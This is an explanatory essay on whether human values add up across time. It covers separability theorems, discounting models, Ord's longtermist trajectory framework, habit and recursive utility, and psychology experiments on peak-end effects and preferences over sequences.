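# Are human values additive across time, and are history-dependent objectives needed?

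## What does it mean for value to add up across times and places?

Philosophers and economists who compare whole courses of events often assume that value is additive, meaning that the whole is worth the sum of what its parts are worth. If a famine destroys the value of one century, the total falls by what that century would have been worth. The other centuries stay as good as they were, unless the famine also changes what happens in them. Total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most total wellbeing, is additive in this sense. The same assumption appears in much recent writing about humanity's long-term future.

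Katja Grace (2019) coined her own name for the idea in *Normative reductionism* and gave a simple test for it. If two histories of the world differ only between two dates, an evaluator can compare them without knowing what happened outside that period. Grace suspected that people's intuitions about this vary. One reader replied that an object's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts, but a book's enjoyability is not the sum of the enjoyabilities of its pages. The dispute is over whether the value of human history adds up the way mass does.

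### Histories, periods and sums

Call a complete course of events, across all the periods and places under evaluation, a history. Divide it into T periods, which may be days or centuries, and write vt for the period value of period t: the value of what happens in that period, taken by itself. An objective is a rule for ranking histories. It is additive if the ranking follows a sum,

V = v1 + v2 + ... + vT,

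possibly with a weight in front of each term. Economists commonly give later periods smaller weights, a practice known as discounting. Places work the same way as times. If the world has several regions, each period contributes one term per region, and V is the sum of them all.

Additivity is closely related to separability. An objective is separable if an evaluator can rank two options by looking only at the parts where they differ. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, state the condition for populations of people: X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. Every additive objective is separable because the terms shared by both options cancel. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that the converse also holds under some further conditions.

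The terms of the sum must not overlap, or some things count twice. The decision-theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the mistake with a renter who scores two flats on location, size and cost. A small central flat gets −2 and a larger suburban one gets 0. The renter then also scores "short commute" and "can get up later", which brings the central flat to 0 and the suburban one to −2. The ranking flips, even though the location score already included both extras. The same mistake can be made with histories. If a war ruins the following decade, that harm should count in the years when people live through it, and counting it in the year of the war as well would count it twice.

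Suppose the world has reached some state, with a certain population, stock of wealth and so on, and two futures F and G are possible from there. An objective is history-dependent if its ranking of F and G can vary with what happened before. An additive objective is not history-dependent, because the past adds the same total P to both options, and P cancels when we compare P + F with P + G.

### Ten periods, four rules

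A local catastrophe destroys the value of one period and leaves events elsewhere unchanged. If one hits the fourth period of a history with ten periods worth 10 each, an evaluator who adds the period values sees the history's value fall from 100 to 90. If the evaluator multiplies them instead, it falls from ten billion to 0. If only the worst period counts, it falls from 10 to 0, and if only the last period counts, it stays at 10.

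Now suppose nobody can undo the damage, so periods four to ten are all worth 0. This lasting catastrophe leaves a sum of 30.

| Rule | No catastrophe | Period four at 0 | Periods four to ten at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Product | 10,000,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst period | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Last period | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the product and the worst-period rule, a history in which everyone recovers after period four is no better than one in which nobody ever recovers. Under the sum, it is better by 60. Under the last-period rule, a disaster followed by a full recovery doesn't reduce the value of a history at all.

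The same example shows history dependence. At the start of period ten, someone chooses between a final period worth 10 and one worth 5. If the earlier periods all went well, all four rules favour the 10. If period four was a 0, the sum and the last-period rule still favour the 10, but the product and the worst-period rule rank the two options equally, because both histories come to 0. Under those two rules, the ranking can depend on the earlier record even when the options and the current state of the world are the same.

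Under the product rule, the past affects a comparison only when a value is zero. If all the values are positive, the past is a common multiplier that cancels from any comparison, much as a past total cancels from a sum. A rule that does not look like a sum can therefore rank histories as a sum would. The last-period rule is technically additive because it is a weighted sum with a weight of 0 on the first nine periods and 1 on the tenth. Whether every period matters therefore depends on the weights, not on additivity alone.

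### Two things called path dependence

The sum falls from 90 to 30 because the disaster in period four made periods five to ten go badly, not because the objective changed. This is called path dependence, and here it is causal. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, from a research organisation that studies the long-term future, is about this causal kind. It argues that some values, institutions and ways of dividing up resources may become fixed within this century, and that civilisation could then follow the course they set for as long as it lasts. An additive objective can account for this lock-in because its effects are included in the values of all the later periods.

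Path dependence can also mean that the past changes how much later events are worth, even when the events themselves are the same. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who likes an occasional glass of wine, but not every day. If a glass is worth 2 after a dry day and −1 after a day with wine, an evaluator can't assign a value to Tuesday's glass without knowing whether the person drank wine on Monday. Another reader who replied to Grace raised a preference that one's beliefs about the past be true. Two people might hold the same belief today and have the same experiences from now on, but by that preference one is worse off if the events the belief is about never happened. Additive objectives rule out path dependence in this evaluative sense.

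Redescribing the periods can make the wine drinker's values additive. The textbook suggests recording, for each day, both whether there was wine and whether there was wine the day before. "Wine after a dry day" and "wine after wine" then become different items with different values, and the drinker can add them up. But the value attached to Tuesday now depends partly on Monday. Taken far enough, this method makes any objective additive, because one could pack the whole past into the description of the final day, or lengthen the periods until a single one covers all of history. The claim that value is additive would then have no content. It is only worth arguing about once the parts are fixed in a way that lets an evaluator value each of them separately.

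### The area under the curve

The philosopher Toby Ord applies the sum to humanity's whole future in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. Longtermists hold, roughly, that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks today. Ord graphs the value of humanity at each moment, v(t), against time. The value of humanity's future, V, is the area under this curve from the present to the end of humanity at time τ. This area is the limit of the sum as the periods shrink to instants, and it equals the curve's average height times its length, V = v̄τ. On this graph, the undamaged ten-period history is a rectangle ten units high and ten long. The local catastrophe cuts a notch out of it, and the lasting one removes everything after the third period.

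Ord's results depend on the additive assumption. For example, in what Ord calls an advancement, humanity reaches each later stage of its development sooner by some small time δt, while the date of its end stays fixed (say, by the death of the sun). Call the first short slice of the original future A and the rest of it B, so that V = A + B. The advanced future skips A, runs through B, and has time at the end for an extra slice C, so its value is B + C. The improvement is therefore C − A, or approximately (vτ − v0)δt, the gap between final and present value multiplied by the time saved. B cancels, even if it covers a billion years, because it is worth the same whether or not A came before it and because Ord gives later dates the same weight as earlier ones. If what came before could change the worth of B, B would no longer cancel.

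Ord's framework requires value to be at least roughly quantitative, so that it makes sense to add it up, and separable across time, so that each contribution to intrinsic value has a date. He defends this assumption first by pointing out that it is compatible with many views of value. The height of the curve can represent happiness minus suffering, but it can also include art, knowledge or the environment, and it can reflect the view that inequality among people alive at the same time is bad in itself. The framework does exclude some views, such as the theory that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, since one century's effect on that average depends on all the others. Ord adopts the framework chiefly because it allows people to compare different trajectories and different ways of changing them. He adds that it does not cover parts of morality unrelated to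 value, such as unbreakable rules.

These are good reasons to use the framework, but they are not arguments that value is separable across time. For the foundations, Ord refers the reader to John Broome's book *Weighing Lives* (2004). But in *The value of living longer*, Broome finds separability of times implausible. He imagines two histories in which exactly two people are alive at every moment, all equally well off. In one history, each person lives twice as long, so fewer people come into existence. The two histories look the same at any given moment, so if times were separable, they would have to be equally good. Broome thinks that is surely wrong, because one long life is better than two short ones in succession.

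A defender of the sum can deny the intuition, and Broome grants that this position might have some philosophical basis. Or the defender can spread the value of a long life over its moments, for instance by counting life expectancy as part of a person's health at each time. Broome replies that this needs a justification. Anyone who already knew the value of the whole could divide it among the moments somehow, but the division would not help them work out the whole. He doubts that a good justification exists for longevity, though he does not claim to have ruled it out. The objection may be only a limited problem for Ord, since his comparisons depend mostly on how long humanity lasts and how well it does, and much less on how the years divide into lives. Still, a careful person could deny separability across times.

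### Choosing what to protect

Decisions about protection usually have uncertain outcomes, and the standard way to evaluate them is by expected value. The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action with an even chance of leading to a history worth 100 or one worth 30 has an expected value of 65. Averaging over possible outcomes is separate from adding over periods, and someone could accept either without the other.

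In the ten-period example, preventing the local catastrophe is worth 10 under the sum and preventing the lasting one is worth 70, so a one-in-seven chance of preventing the lasting catastrophe is as good as a certainty of preventing the local one. Under the worst-period rule, the two catastrophes are equally bad, so preventing the local one for certain is always better than having only a chance of preventing the lasting one. Under the last-period rule, preventing the local catastrophe is worth nothing. If period four is already lost, protecting periods five to ten is still worth 60 under the sum but nothing under the product.

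Duration matters just as much. Ord mentions saving an ecosystem, a species or a work of art, which on some views has value in proportion to how long the thing saved lasts. Suppose that losing one such thing in period four reduces value by 1 in that period and in every later one. The total loss is 7 over ten periods, which is less than the loss from the local catastrophe, but 997 over a thousand periods.

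Existential risks, at the far end of this scale, threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential irrevocably. Ord treats the future after such a catastrophe as worth approximately nothing. Raising the chance of avoiding one from 80 to 81 per cent therefore increases the expected value of the whole future by 1.25 per cent, and this gain is larger the longer and better that future would be. He calculates that advancing all progress by a year is roughly as important as a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds of survival, if the future lasts a million years and the gap between final and present value is about as large as the average value. He thinks the improvement in the odds is much easier to achieve.

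That ranking depends on adding value up. Tarsney and Thomas explain that with an additive objective, the difference an action makes grows in proportion to the number of people it affects, other things being equal, and a long future could contain an enormous number of people. If the value of the world is instead the average wellbeing of everyone in it, adding even a huge number of good lives may raise the average only a little, and improving the lives of people who already exist can be better than ensuring that those future people exist.

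## Under what conditions can preferences over histories be written as a sum?

To write the value of a history as a sum, we need a number for each period. Debreu's theorem starts with only a ranking of whole histories and gives conditions under which such numbers exist, so that ordering histories by their sums reproduces the original ranking.

Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives a general form of the theorem. Suppose that at least three periods matter, in the sense that changing what happens in one of them alone can make a history better or worse. Write xt for what happens in period t. Then the ranking matches a continuous sum

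V = v1(x1) + v2(x2) + ... + vT(xT)

if and only if it is complete, transitive, continuous and separable. A complete ranking covers any two histories. In a continuous one, if A is better than B, then histories close enough to A are also better than B. Separability here has to hold for every group of periods.

An evaluator who ranks histories by their first period, and looks at the second only to break ties, has separable preferences, but they are not continuous, and no sum of real numbers reproduces them. The worst-period rule is continuous but violates separability. It ranks (10, 10, 10) above (10, 5, 5), yet the two histories tie if the first period in both drops to 0.

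Checking each period separately cannot establish that preferences over histories can be written as a sum. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* describes a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of petrol, and the bicycle if she has none. Her choice between the two depends on the petrol, even though she may never mind having more of any one good.

### Why three periods are enough and two are not

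The proof uses indifferences to build a measuring scale. Suppose there are three periods, and we call a baseline outcome in each one 0. We call a small improvement in the first period one step. We then find improvements in the second and third periods that the evaluator considers exactly as good, so that (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are equally good.

The histories (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are equally good and agree in the third period. By separability, they remain equally good when that period rises to 1 in both, so (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are equally good. By the same reasoning, (1, 1, 0) is as good as both. We then choose a second step in each period so that (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) are each as good as these histories.

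If the steps are to add up, (2, 1, 0) must be exactly as good as (1, 2, 0). It is, because both are as good as (1, 1, 1):

- (2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) are equally good and share their second period. Raising it by one step gives (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).
- (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are equally good and share their first period. Raising it by one step gives (1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

The evaluator can repeat this with smaller and smaller steps, and continuity determines the values in between. The number of steps in a period is its period value.

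With only two periods, there is no third period to link the other two. Bergstrom gives the formula U = x + y + xy², where more of either good is always better. (1, 1) and (3, 0) both score 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both score 17. If a sum could represent this ranking, adding the two equalities and cancelling the shared terms would show that (1, 2) is as good as (8, 0). But they score 7 and 8, so no sum can represent this ranking. For two periods, Debreu therefore needed an extra condition, double cancellation, which requires this kind of cancelling to work.

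The sum is also unique except for its unit and zero points. Any other sum that represents the same ranking can be obtained by multiplying all the period values by the same positive number and perhaps adding a constant to each period's values. So if ruining the fourth period is twice as large a loss as ruining the fifth in one sum, it is twice as large in every other sum for that ranking.

### Gorman's shortcut

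Checking every group of periods for separability would take 1,022 checks for ten periods, leaving out the empty group and the group of all ten. W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that a few checks are enough. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) restates the result. If two groups overlap, neither contains the other, and each is separable from everything outside it, then so are their union, their overlap, the part of each that lies outside the other, and those two parts taken together.

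With ten periods, only the nine neighbouring pairs need to be checked, from periods one and two up to nine and ten. If the trade-offs within each pair don't depend on any other period, Gorman's theorem implies that the same holds for every other group of periods. This makes additivity harder to reject than it looks, because someone who accepts that trade-offs between neighbouring decades never depend on any other decade cannot also claim that distant centuries affect each other's worth. An objection to additivity therefore has to show that at least one neighbouring pair fails. For example, if someone likes wine only now and then, their trade-off between wine on Tuesday and wine on Wednesday depends on whether they had wine on Monday, so that pair fails.

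The theorem needs strict separability. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples where the groups are only non-strictly separable and Gorman's conclusion fails. The worst-period rule illustrates the problem, since changing the periods that two histories share can turn a preference between them into a tie but can never reverse it.

The usual proofs also assume that every combination of period outcomes is possible. Bergstrom notes that this rules out cases where what can happen in one group depends on what happens in another. Such cases are common in real histories. For example, a flourishing century can't follow extinction. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets*, argues that the literature has underestimated the difficulties that arise when some combinations are missing. Broome likewise warns, in *The Separability Theorems* (2017), that the published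 proofs depend on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts. An evaluator can fill the gaps by ranking imaginary histories, including ones in which a good century follows extinction, but it is doubtful that people have firm preferences about those.

### What a coin flip adds

Debreu's theorem is about histories that are certain to happen. Writing preferences over risky histories as a sum requires further conditions. Suppose a good period is worth 10 and a bad one 0, and compare two coin flips that each determine a two-period history. One flip gives (good, good) on heads and (bad, bad) on tails. The other gives (good, bad) on heads and (bad, good) on tails. Under either flip, each period has an even chance of being good. An evaluator who adds up expected period values gets 10 for both flips and is indifferent between them.

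Someone might prefer the mixed flip because it guarantees one good period, or the all-or-nothing flip because only it can give two good periods. Experimenters have offered people choices like this, and the same question arises for two generations instead of two periods.

Either preference between the two flips is compatible with ranking sure histories by a sum. Suppose an evaluator maximises the expected square root of the total. Square roots preserve order, so this evaluator ranks sure histories exactly as the plain sum does. But the all-or-nothing flip scores (√20 + √0)/2, or about 2.2, and the mixed flip scores √10, or about 3.2. If the evaluator squares the total instead, the all-or-nothing flip scores 200 and the mixed flip scores 100. Preferences over gambles can be written as an expected sum only if the evaluator is indifferent between any two gambles that give each period the same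 probabilities of each outcome, however outcomes are correlated across periods.

Taking the square root of the total also makes choices about the future depend on the past. Consider a choice between a future worth 6 for certain and a future with an even chance of 20 or 0. If the past total is 0, the safe future scores about 2.4 and the gamble about 2.2. If the past total is 100, the safe future scores √106, about 10.3, and the gamble scores (√120 + √100)/2, about 10.5. The higher past total therefore leads the evaluator to choose the gamble. So an objective that is additive over certain histories can still depend on the past when outcomes are uncertain.

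Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked with utility independence, a weaker condition than indifference between the two flips. A group of periods is utility independent if, when the other periods are held fixed, the evaluator's preferences among gambles over the group do not depend on what the other periods are fixed at. Keeney contrasts this with preferential independence, which is Gorman's separability and concerns only sure outcomes. Utility independence implies preferential independence because a sure outcome is a gamble with one result. The square-root evaluator satisfies preferential independence but not utility independence.

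If every group of periods is utility independent, the utility of a history must take one of two forms. Let ut be the utility of period t on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and kt a positive weight. The additive form is

U = k1u1 + k2u2 + ... + kTuT,

and the multiplicative form is

1 + KU = (1 + Kk1u1)(1 + Kk2u2)...(1 + KkTuT),

where K is a constant other than 0 that makes the best possible history score 1. An evaluator doesn't have to check every group here either. Keeney's earlier paper *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) reaches the same two forms from as many assumptions as there are attributes, and each assumption involves only trade-offs between two attributes or gambles over one.

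For two periods, the multiplicative form expands to U = k1u1 + k2u2 + Kk1k2u1u2, and the evaluator's preference between the two coin flips shows the sign of K. The all-or-nothing flip always scores 0.5. If both weights are 0.6, K is about −0.56 and the mixed flip scores 0.6, so the evaluator prefers it. If both weights are 0.4, K is 1.25 and the mixed flip scores only 0.4. If both weights are 0.5, K is 0 and the last term disappears, which leaves the additive form.

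Such an evaluator cares about how good and bad periods are combined, but past periods do not affect how it ranks the remaining options, whether safe or risky, because the factors for those periods are by then fixed positive numbers. A ruined period, with u_t = 0, contributes a factor of 1, so it does not wipe out the whole history as it would if we simply multiplied the period values.

### Discounted sums

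Nothing so far makes the terms of a sum resemble one another. Debreu's theorem would allow an evaluator to care about knowledge in one century and comfort in the next. Economists usually assume something much more specific, the discounted utility model that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937:

V = u(c0) + δu(c1) + δ²u(c2) + ...

Here ct is consumption t periods from now, u is the same function in every period, and δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, value ten periods from now counts for about 35 per cent of value today. Samuelson thought it arbitrary to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he denied any connection between the sum and welfare. Economists later used the model to describe behaviour and to recommend policy.

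Tjalling Koopmans derived the formula from axioms in 1960. Besides conditions like continuity and separability, his axioms include stationarity. Under stationarity, the ranking of two streams does not change when both are delayed by the same amount behind a common start. If the ranking is additive, this implies that the weights are powers of δ. Suppose v0(c0) + v1(c1) + v2(c2) + ... represents the ranking. Delay every stream by one period, and its value becomes v1(c0) + v2(c1) + v3(c2) + ..., plus a constant for the common start. By stationarity, this second sum must rank streams as the first does. Two sums that give the same ranking can differ only in their unit and zero points. So v1 is δ times v0, v2 is δ times v1 with the same δ, and so on, apart from constants that don't affect the ranking.

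The result concerns a ranking that someone holds at one moment. Koopmans and his co-authors pointed out in 1964 that stationarity does not imply that the same ranking will apply a period later. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) shows how easily economists overlook this, and separates stationarity from two other properties. Time invariance means that the evaluator uses the same rule for ranking futures at every date, with time counted from that date. Time consistency means that a plan preferred today is still preferred when its later steps come due.

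Any two of time consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third. For example, suppose an evaluator is time consistent and time invariant, and compares two futures that begin tomorrow and follow the same events today. Time consistency implies that the evaluator ranks them the same way today as tomorrow. Time invariance implies that tomorrow's ranking matches how the evaluator would rank the same two futures today if they began today. Delaying both futures by a day therefore doesn't change their ranking, as stationarity requires.

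### Additive preferences that reverse plans

Under hyperbolic discounting, the evaluator weights value t periods away by 1/(1 + t), so the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. At any given date, the evaluator's objective is a weighted sum, so it is as additive as Samuelson's.

Suppose a town can give up 10 units of value in period four to prevent a loss of 15 in period five, and it discounts value t periods away by dividing it by t + 1. In period zero, the sacrifice counts as 10/5 = 2 and the prevented loss as 15/6 = 2.5, so the town approves the plan. In period four, the sacrifice counts as 10 and the prevented loss as 15/2 = 7.5, so the town abandons it. The town has learned nothing new, and past events don't enter the calculation. It reverses its decision because it starts counting again from each new present. With a constant discount factor of 0.8 per period, the prevented loss counts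 for 1.2 times as much as the sacrifice at both dates, so the town keeps the plan.

| How the evaluator weights later periods | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant discount factor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1/(1 + t), counting from each new present | No | Yes | No |
| 1/(1 + t), always counting from one fixed date | No | No | Yes |
| Discount factor that changes as the evaluator ages | Yes | No | No |

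Many economists use a simpler version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which applies an extra penalty to every period except the present. Millner and Heal classify it as time invariant, so it belongs with the second row. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions people who favor the present in this way, wanting their future selves to study and exercise but choosing burgers and television today.

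Fixing the starting date, as in the third row, removes the reversals. The town then keeps its promise in period four because it still weights periods four and five by 1/5 and 1/6. Groups whose members discount at different rates also have to choose between consistency and time invariance. But giving up time invariance doesn't have to make an objective history-dependent, because, as Millner and Heal point out, some preferences ignore past consumption without being time invariant. The evaluator in the third row, for example, needs to know the date but not what happened before it.

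### Impatience and the chance of survival

There are two reasons to multiply the value of later periods by a number below 1. An impatient evaluator cares less about a period because it is later. A patient evaluator may still weight each period by the probability that civilisation survives to it, because a period that never happens contributes nothing. If civilisation has a constant 1 per cent chance of ending in each period, the survival weights are 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on, the same weights that a discount factor of 0.99 gives.

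A 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in each period gives the same weights as 1 per cent impatience, but people may be able to reduce the risk. Suppose each period that happens is worth 1, and only the catastrophe can end the sequence. With no impatience, the expected total is 100, and halving the risk to 0.5 per cent raises it to 200. If the evaluator also applies an impatience factor of 0.99, the expected total is about 50, and halving the risk raises it to about 67. If an analyst treats the whole 1 per cent as impatience, the model contains no risk to reduce, so protection against the catastrophe looks worthless.

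Survival weights can also look hyperbolic without giving the evaluator a reason to change plans. Suppose the chance of collapse is 20 per cent before the next period and 1 per cent before each period after that. Today's weights are then 1, 0.8, 0.792, 0.784 and so on, falling steeply at first and then slowly. If civilisation survives to the next period, the evaluator updates the probabilities and the weights become 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on. The ratios between the remaining periods' weights are unchanged, so the evaluator still prefers the original plan.

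Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, keep impatience and survival apart in a model of climate collapse. Their planner maximises expected utility, has stationary preferences, and ranks sure consumption paths separably. Given these assumptions, only two forms remain. Normalise utility so that life after the collapse is worth 0. If the collapse comes at time t, the planner's utility is either a discounted total up to t, with impatience rate θ, or

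U = (1 − e^(−εS))/ε,

where S is the undiscounted total up to t and ε measures how averse the planner is to risk about that total. This is the multiplicative form again, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials.

In the additive case the planner discounts at the rate θ + μ, where θ is the rate of impatience and μ is the risk of collapse per unit of time. In the multiplicative case there is no θ, and the rate is μ + εu(c), where u(c) is current utility. A planner with no impatience therefore still discounts, because of the danger of collapse and an added reluctance to see history cut off early. Bommier and colleagues add that, within expected utility theory, nobody can have both impatience and aversion to risk about the total without giving up stationarity. They don't claim that either model is more appropriate. The additive model gives different generations different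 weights if θ is positive. The multiplicative model may favour policies that reduce the collective risk even when they are not best for the expected welfare of individuals.

### Habits and recursive utility

In models of habit formation, the value of consumption depends on past consumption. Qin and Rommeswinkel (2017), in *Conditionally Additive Utility Representations*, give axioms for a version in which only the previous period counts:

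V = u1(c1, c0) + u2(c2, c1) + ... + uT(cT, cT−1).

Preferences here violate Debreu's separability but satisfy a weaker form of it. Once we fix what happens in one period, preferences about earlier periods and preferences about later periods are independent of each other. Qin and Rommeswinkel also need a condition similar to double cancellation, but stronger, to put the values of different terms on a common scale.

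Suppose a period with consumption c that follows a period with consumption b is worth √(c − b/2). Consider a rising future, with consumption of 6 and then 10, and a falling one, with consumption of 9 and then 6. If consumption was 2 in the period before, the rising future scores about 4.9 and the falling one about 4.1. If it was 12, the rising future scores only about 2.6, because the drop from 12 to 6 makes its first period worth 0, and the falling one scores about 3.0. The ranking of the same two futures therefore depends on past consumption.

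So habit formation does make value depend on the past, but how much depends on what counts as the present state. If the rich period left people with a craving, that craving is part of the present state, and an evaluator who knows about it doesn't need the history. If the evaluator objects to the decline itself, even when the people living through it feel no such objection, the present state may not contain the relevant information.

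Recursive utility drops additivity in another way. David Kreps and Evan Porteus set out the general framework in 1978, and Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin gave it its best-known form in 1989. The evaluator works backwards from the future, and at each date combines current consumption with the value of what may come next:

Vt = [ct^ρ + δ(E[Vt+1^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ).

E is the expected value. ρ determines how willing the evaluator is to move consumption between periods, and α determines the evaluator's attitude to risk. In the ordinary discounted model, the curvature of u determines both. If nothing is uncertain, α cancels and the formula ranks streams by a discounted sum of ct^ρ. If ρ = α, the formula ranks risky streams by the expected value of that sum.

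When ρ and α differ, the evaluator cares about when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose ρ = 1, α = 1/2 and δ = 1. Consumption is 0 in the first period, 9 in the second, and either 16 or 0 in the third, depending on a fair coin flip. If the coin is flipped in the third period, the gamble is worth (½√16 + ½√0)² = 4 and the whole prospect is worth 9 + 4 = 13. If the coin is flipped before the second period begins, the evaluator will then face a future worth either 25 or 9, so the prospect is worth (½√25 + ½√9)² = 16. The evaluator therefore prefers the earlier flip, even though the odds are the same and no one can act on the early news.

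This formula contains only current consumption and what may follow it, so Epstein–Zin preferences do not depend on past consumption. Like the multiplicative form, they differ from the additive form in how they treat future risk, and both can favour the mixed coin flip over the all-or-nothing one. Bommier and colleagues chose the multiplicative form for their climate model. They object that the recursive approach can violate monotonicity, the principle that an evaluator should not choose an option if another would turn out better whatever happens.

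## Do people judge their own lives period by period?

Debreu's conditions describe preferences, so experimenters can test whether people meet them. The tests use histories that last minutes, weeks or, at most, one imagined life. If people valued these histories by adding up the parts, they would always judge an episode to be worse with an extra minute of pain, and their choice about two weekends would never depend on a third weekend that is the same either way. Many people break both rules. How much this counts against additivity depends on why they do. Someone who misjudges a past experience has made an error, but someone who knows all the facts and still cares about the order of events may be expressing a value.

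### How people remember pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most still found painful. Half the students did the long trial first. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short trial and more.

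The students also reported their discomfort from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 14. It averaged about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and fell by about 2.7 during the last 30 seconds of the long one. According to what psychologists call the peak-end rule, people judge an episode by the average of its worst and final moments. If we take the 60-second reading as the worst moment, the short trial scores about 8.4 and the long trial about 7.0. The rule also fits the choices of the 11 students whose discomfort hardly fell at the end, six of whom chose the short trial and five the long. Of the other 21, 17 chose the long trial. In a repeat of the experiment without the moment-by-moment reports, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

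People who judge by the peak and the end give little weight to how long an episode lasts, a pattern that psychologists call duration neglect. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people read discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than the shorter 2, 5, 8. The peak and the end together explained 94 per cent of the variation in their judgments, and duration explained only another 3 per cent. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found the same pattern in patients whose colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The pain these patients remembered correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain in the last three minutes, and they did not remember long procedures as particularly bad.

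*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) then tested whether a gentler ending would change how patients remembered the procedure. The researchers randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients in the second group reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). Over the next five years or so, 53 per cent of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. After adjustment for patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors found, the odds of returning were 41 per cent higher in the group with the gentler ending, but this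 estimate was very uncertain.

The trial is stronger evidence for the effect of a gentle ending than for the peak-end rule. Remembered pain correlated 0.56 with average pain over the whole procedure, 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with the final pain and only 0.10 with duration. These patients' memories were therefore closest to an average. An average differs from a sum because adding a mildly painful minute to a very painful procedure lowers the average but raises the total. Across the wider literature, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found a large peak-end effect that held up across the conditions they examined and was stronger than the effect of duration.

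Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake. The students tended to say, wrongly, that it had caused less discomfort overall. Most of them knew that it had lasted longer but did not use this knowledge. The researchers doubted that anyone who had just spent 60 seconds in cold water would choose 30 more seconds of slowly warming water over a dry towel. Presentation also matters. In *Duration neglect by numbers*, Liersch and McKenzie (2009) found that people neglected duration when they saw an experience as a list of numbers, but not when they saw it as a graph.

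These results give little reason to think that pain isn't additive over time. They show that people use a shortcut when they look back, which can lead them to choose something worse. Someone who thinks experiences add up over time can also explain why a doctor might prolong a colonoscopy. If a better memory of the procedure brings a patient back for screening that prevents cancer, the benefit comes in the later years, when the patient is healthy.

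### Choosing the order in advance

Memory of an episode cannot distort a choice about future events. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule two weekend trips, one to see friends and one to see an irritating aunt. Ninety per cent put the aunt first when the trips were on consecutive weekends, but only 52 per cent did when the trips were six months apart. *Negative Time Preference* (1991), by the same researchers, had reported that most people find a steadily worsening series close to the least attractive order.

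A sum can represent a preference for improvement by giving later periods more weight, but the weights needed to fit people's choices are not consistent. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 95 Harvard students about a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant. Among those who preferred French food to Greek, 80 per cent wanted the dinner in one month rather than two, as if the first month had more weight. When they would also get a Greek dinner in the other month, 57 per cent put the French dinner second, as if the second month had more weight. The same thing happened when a dinner at home replaced the Greek one. Most people eat at home on most nights, so this version described nearly the same two histories as the original choice, yet the majority preference reversed. This is better evidence that descriptions affect choices than that the students have a settled value that cannot be written as a sum.

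In another experiment, researchers asked 51 museum visitors to imagine whole sequences of five Saturday evenings, all spent at home except for one French dinner. Given a choice between having the dinner on the first or third Saturday, 88 per cent chose the third. When the researchers added a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday to both options, 51 per cent chose to have the French dinner on the first. The lobster dinner is the same in both options, so it would cancel from any weighted sum, but at least 39 per cent of the visitors must have changed their ranking because of it.

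Loewenstein and Prelec explain the change by two wishes: that things should get better, and that good things should be spread out. Let ut be the value of period t on its own. For each date t, let dt be the value a person would have received by then if the total had been spread evenly, minus the value they have actually received. A positive dt means that better periods are still to come. The value of the sequence is

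V = Σut + βΣdt + σΣ|dt|,

where β is positive for someone who likes improvement and σ is negative for someone who dislikes an uneven spread. The table shows a shortened version with three weekends. An evening at home is worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster 2, with β = 0.1 and σ = −0.2.

| First, second and third weekend | Plain sum | Value including order |
|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | 1 | 0.70 |
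| Home, French, home | 1 | 0.87 |
| French, home, lobster | 3 | 2.90 |
| Home, French, lobster | 3 | 2.80 |

Someone with these preferences delays the French dinner if there is no lobster and has it early if there is. Their objective is also history-dependent, because a bad weekend can change the best plan for the weekends after it, even if it has no lasting effects. Suppose the first weekend is over and they can have a treat worth 2 on the second or the third. If the first weekend was ordinary, worth 0, waiting is better (1.80 versus 1.73). If it was miserable, worth −2, having the treat immediately is better (−0.2 versus −0.4).

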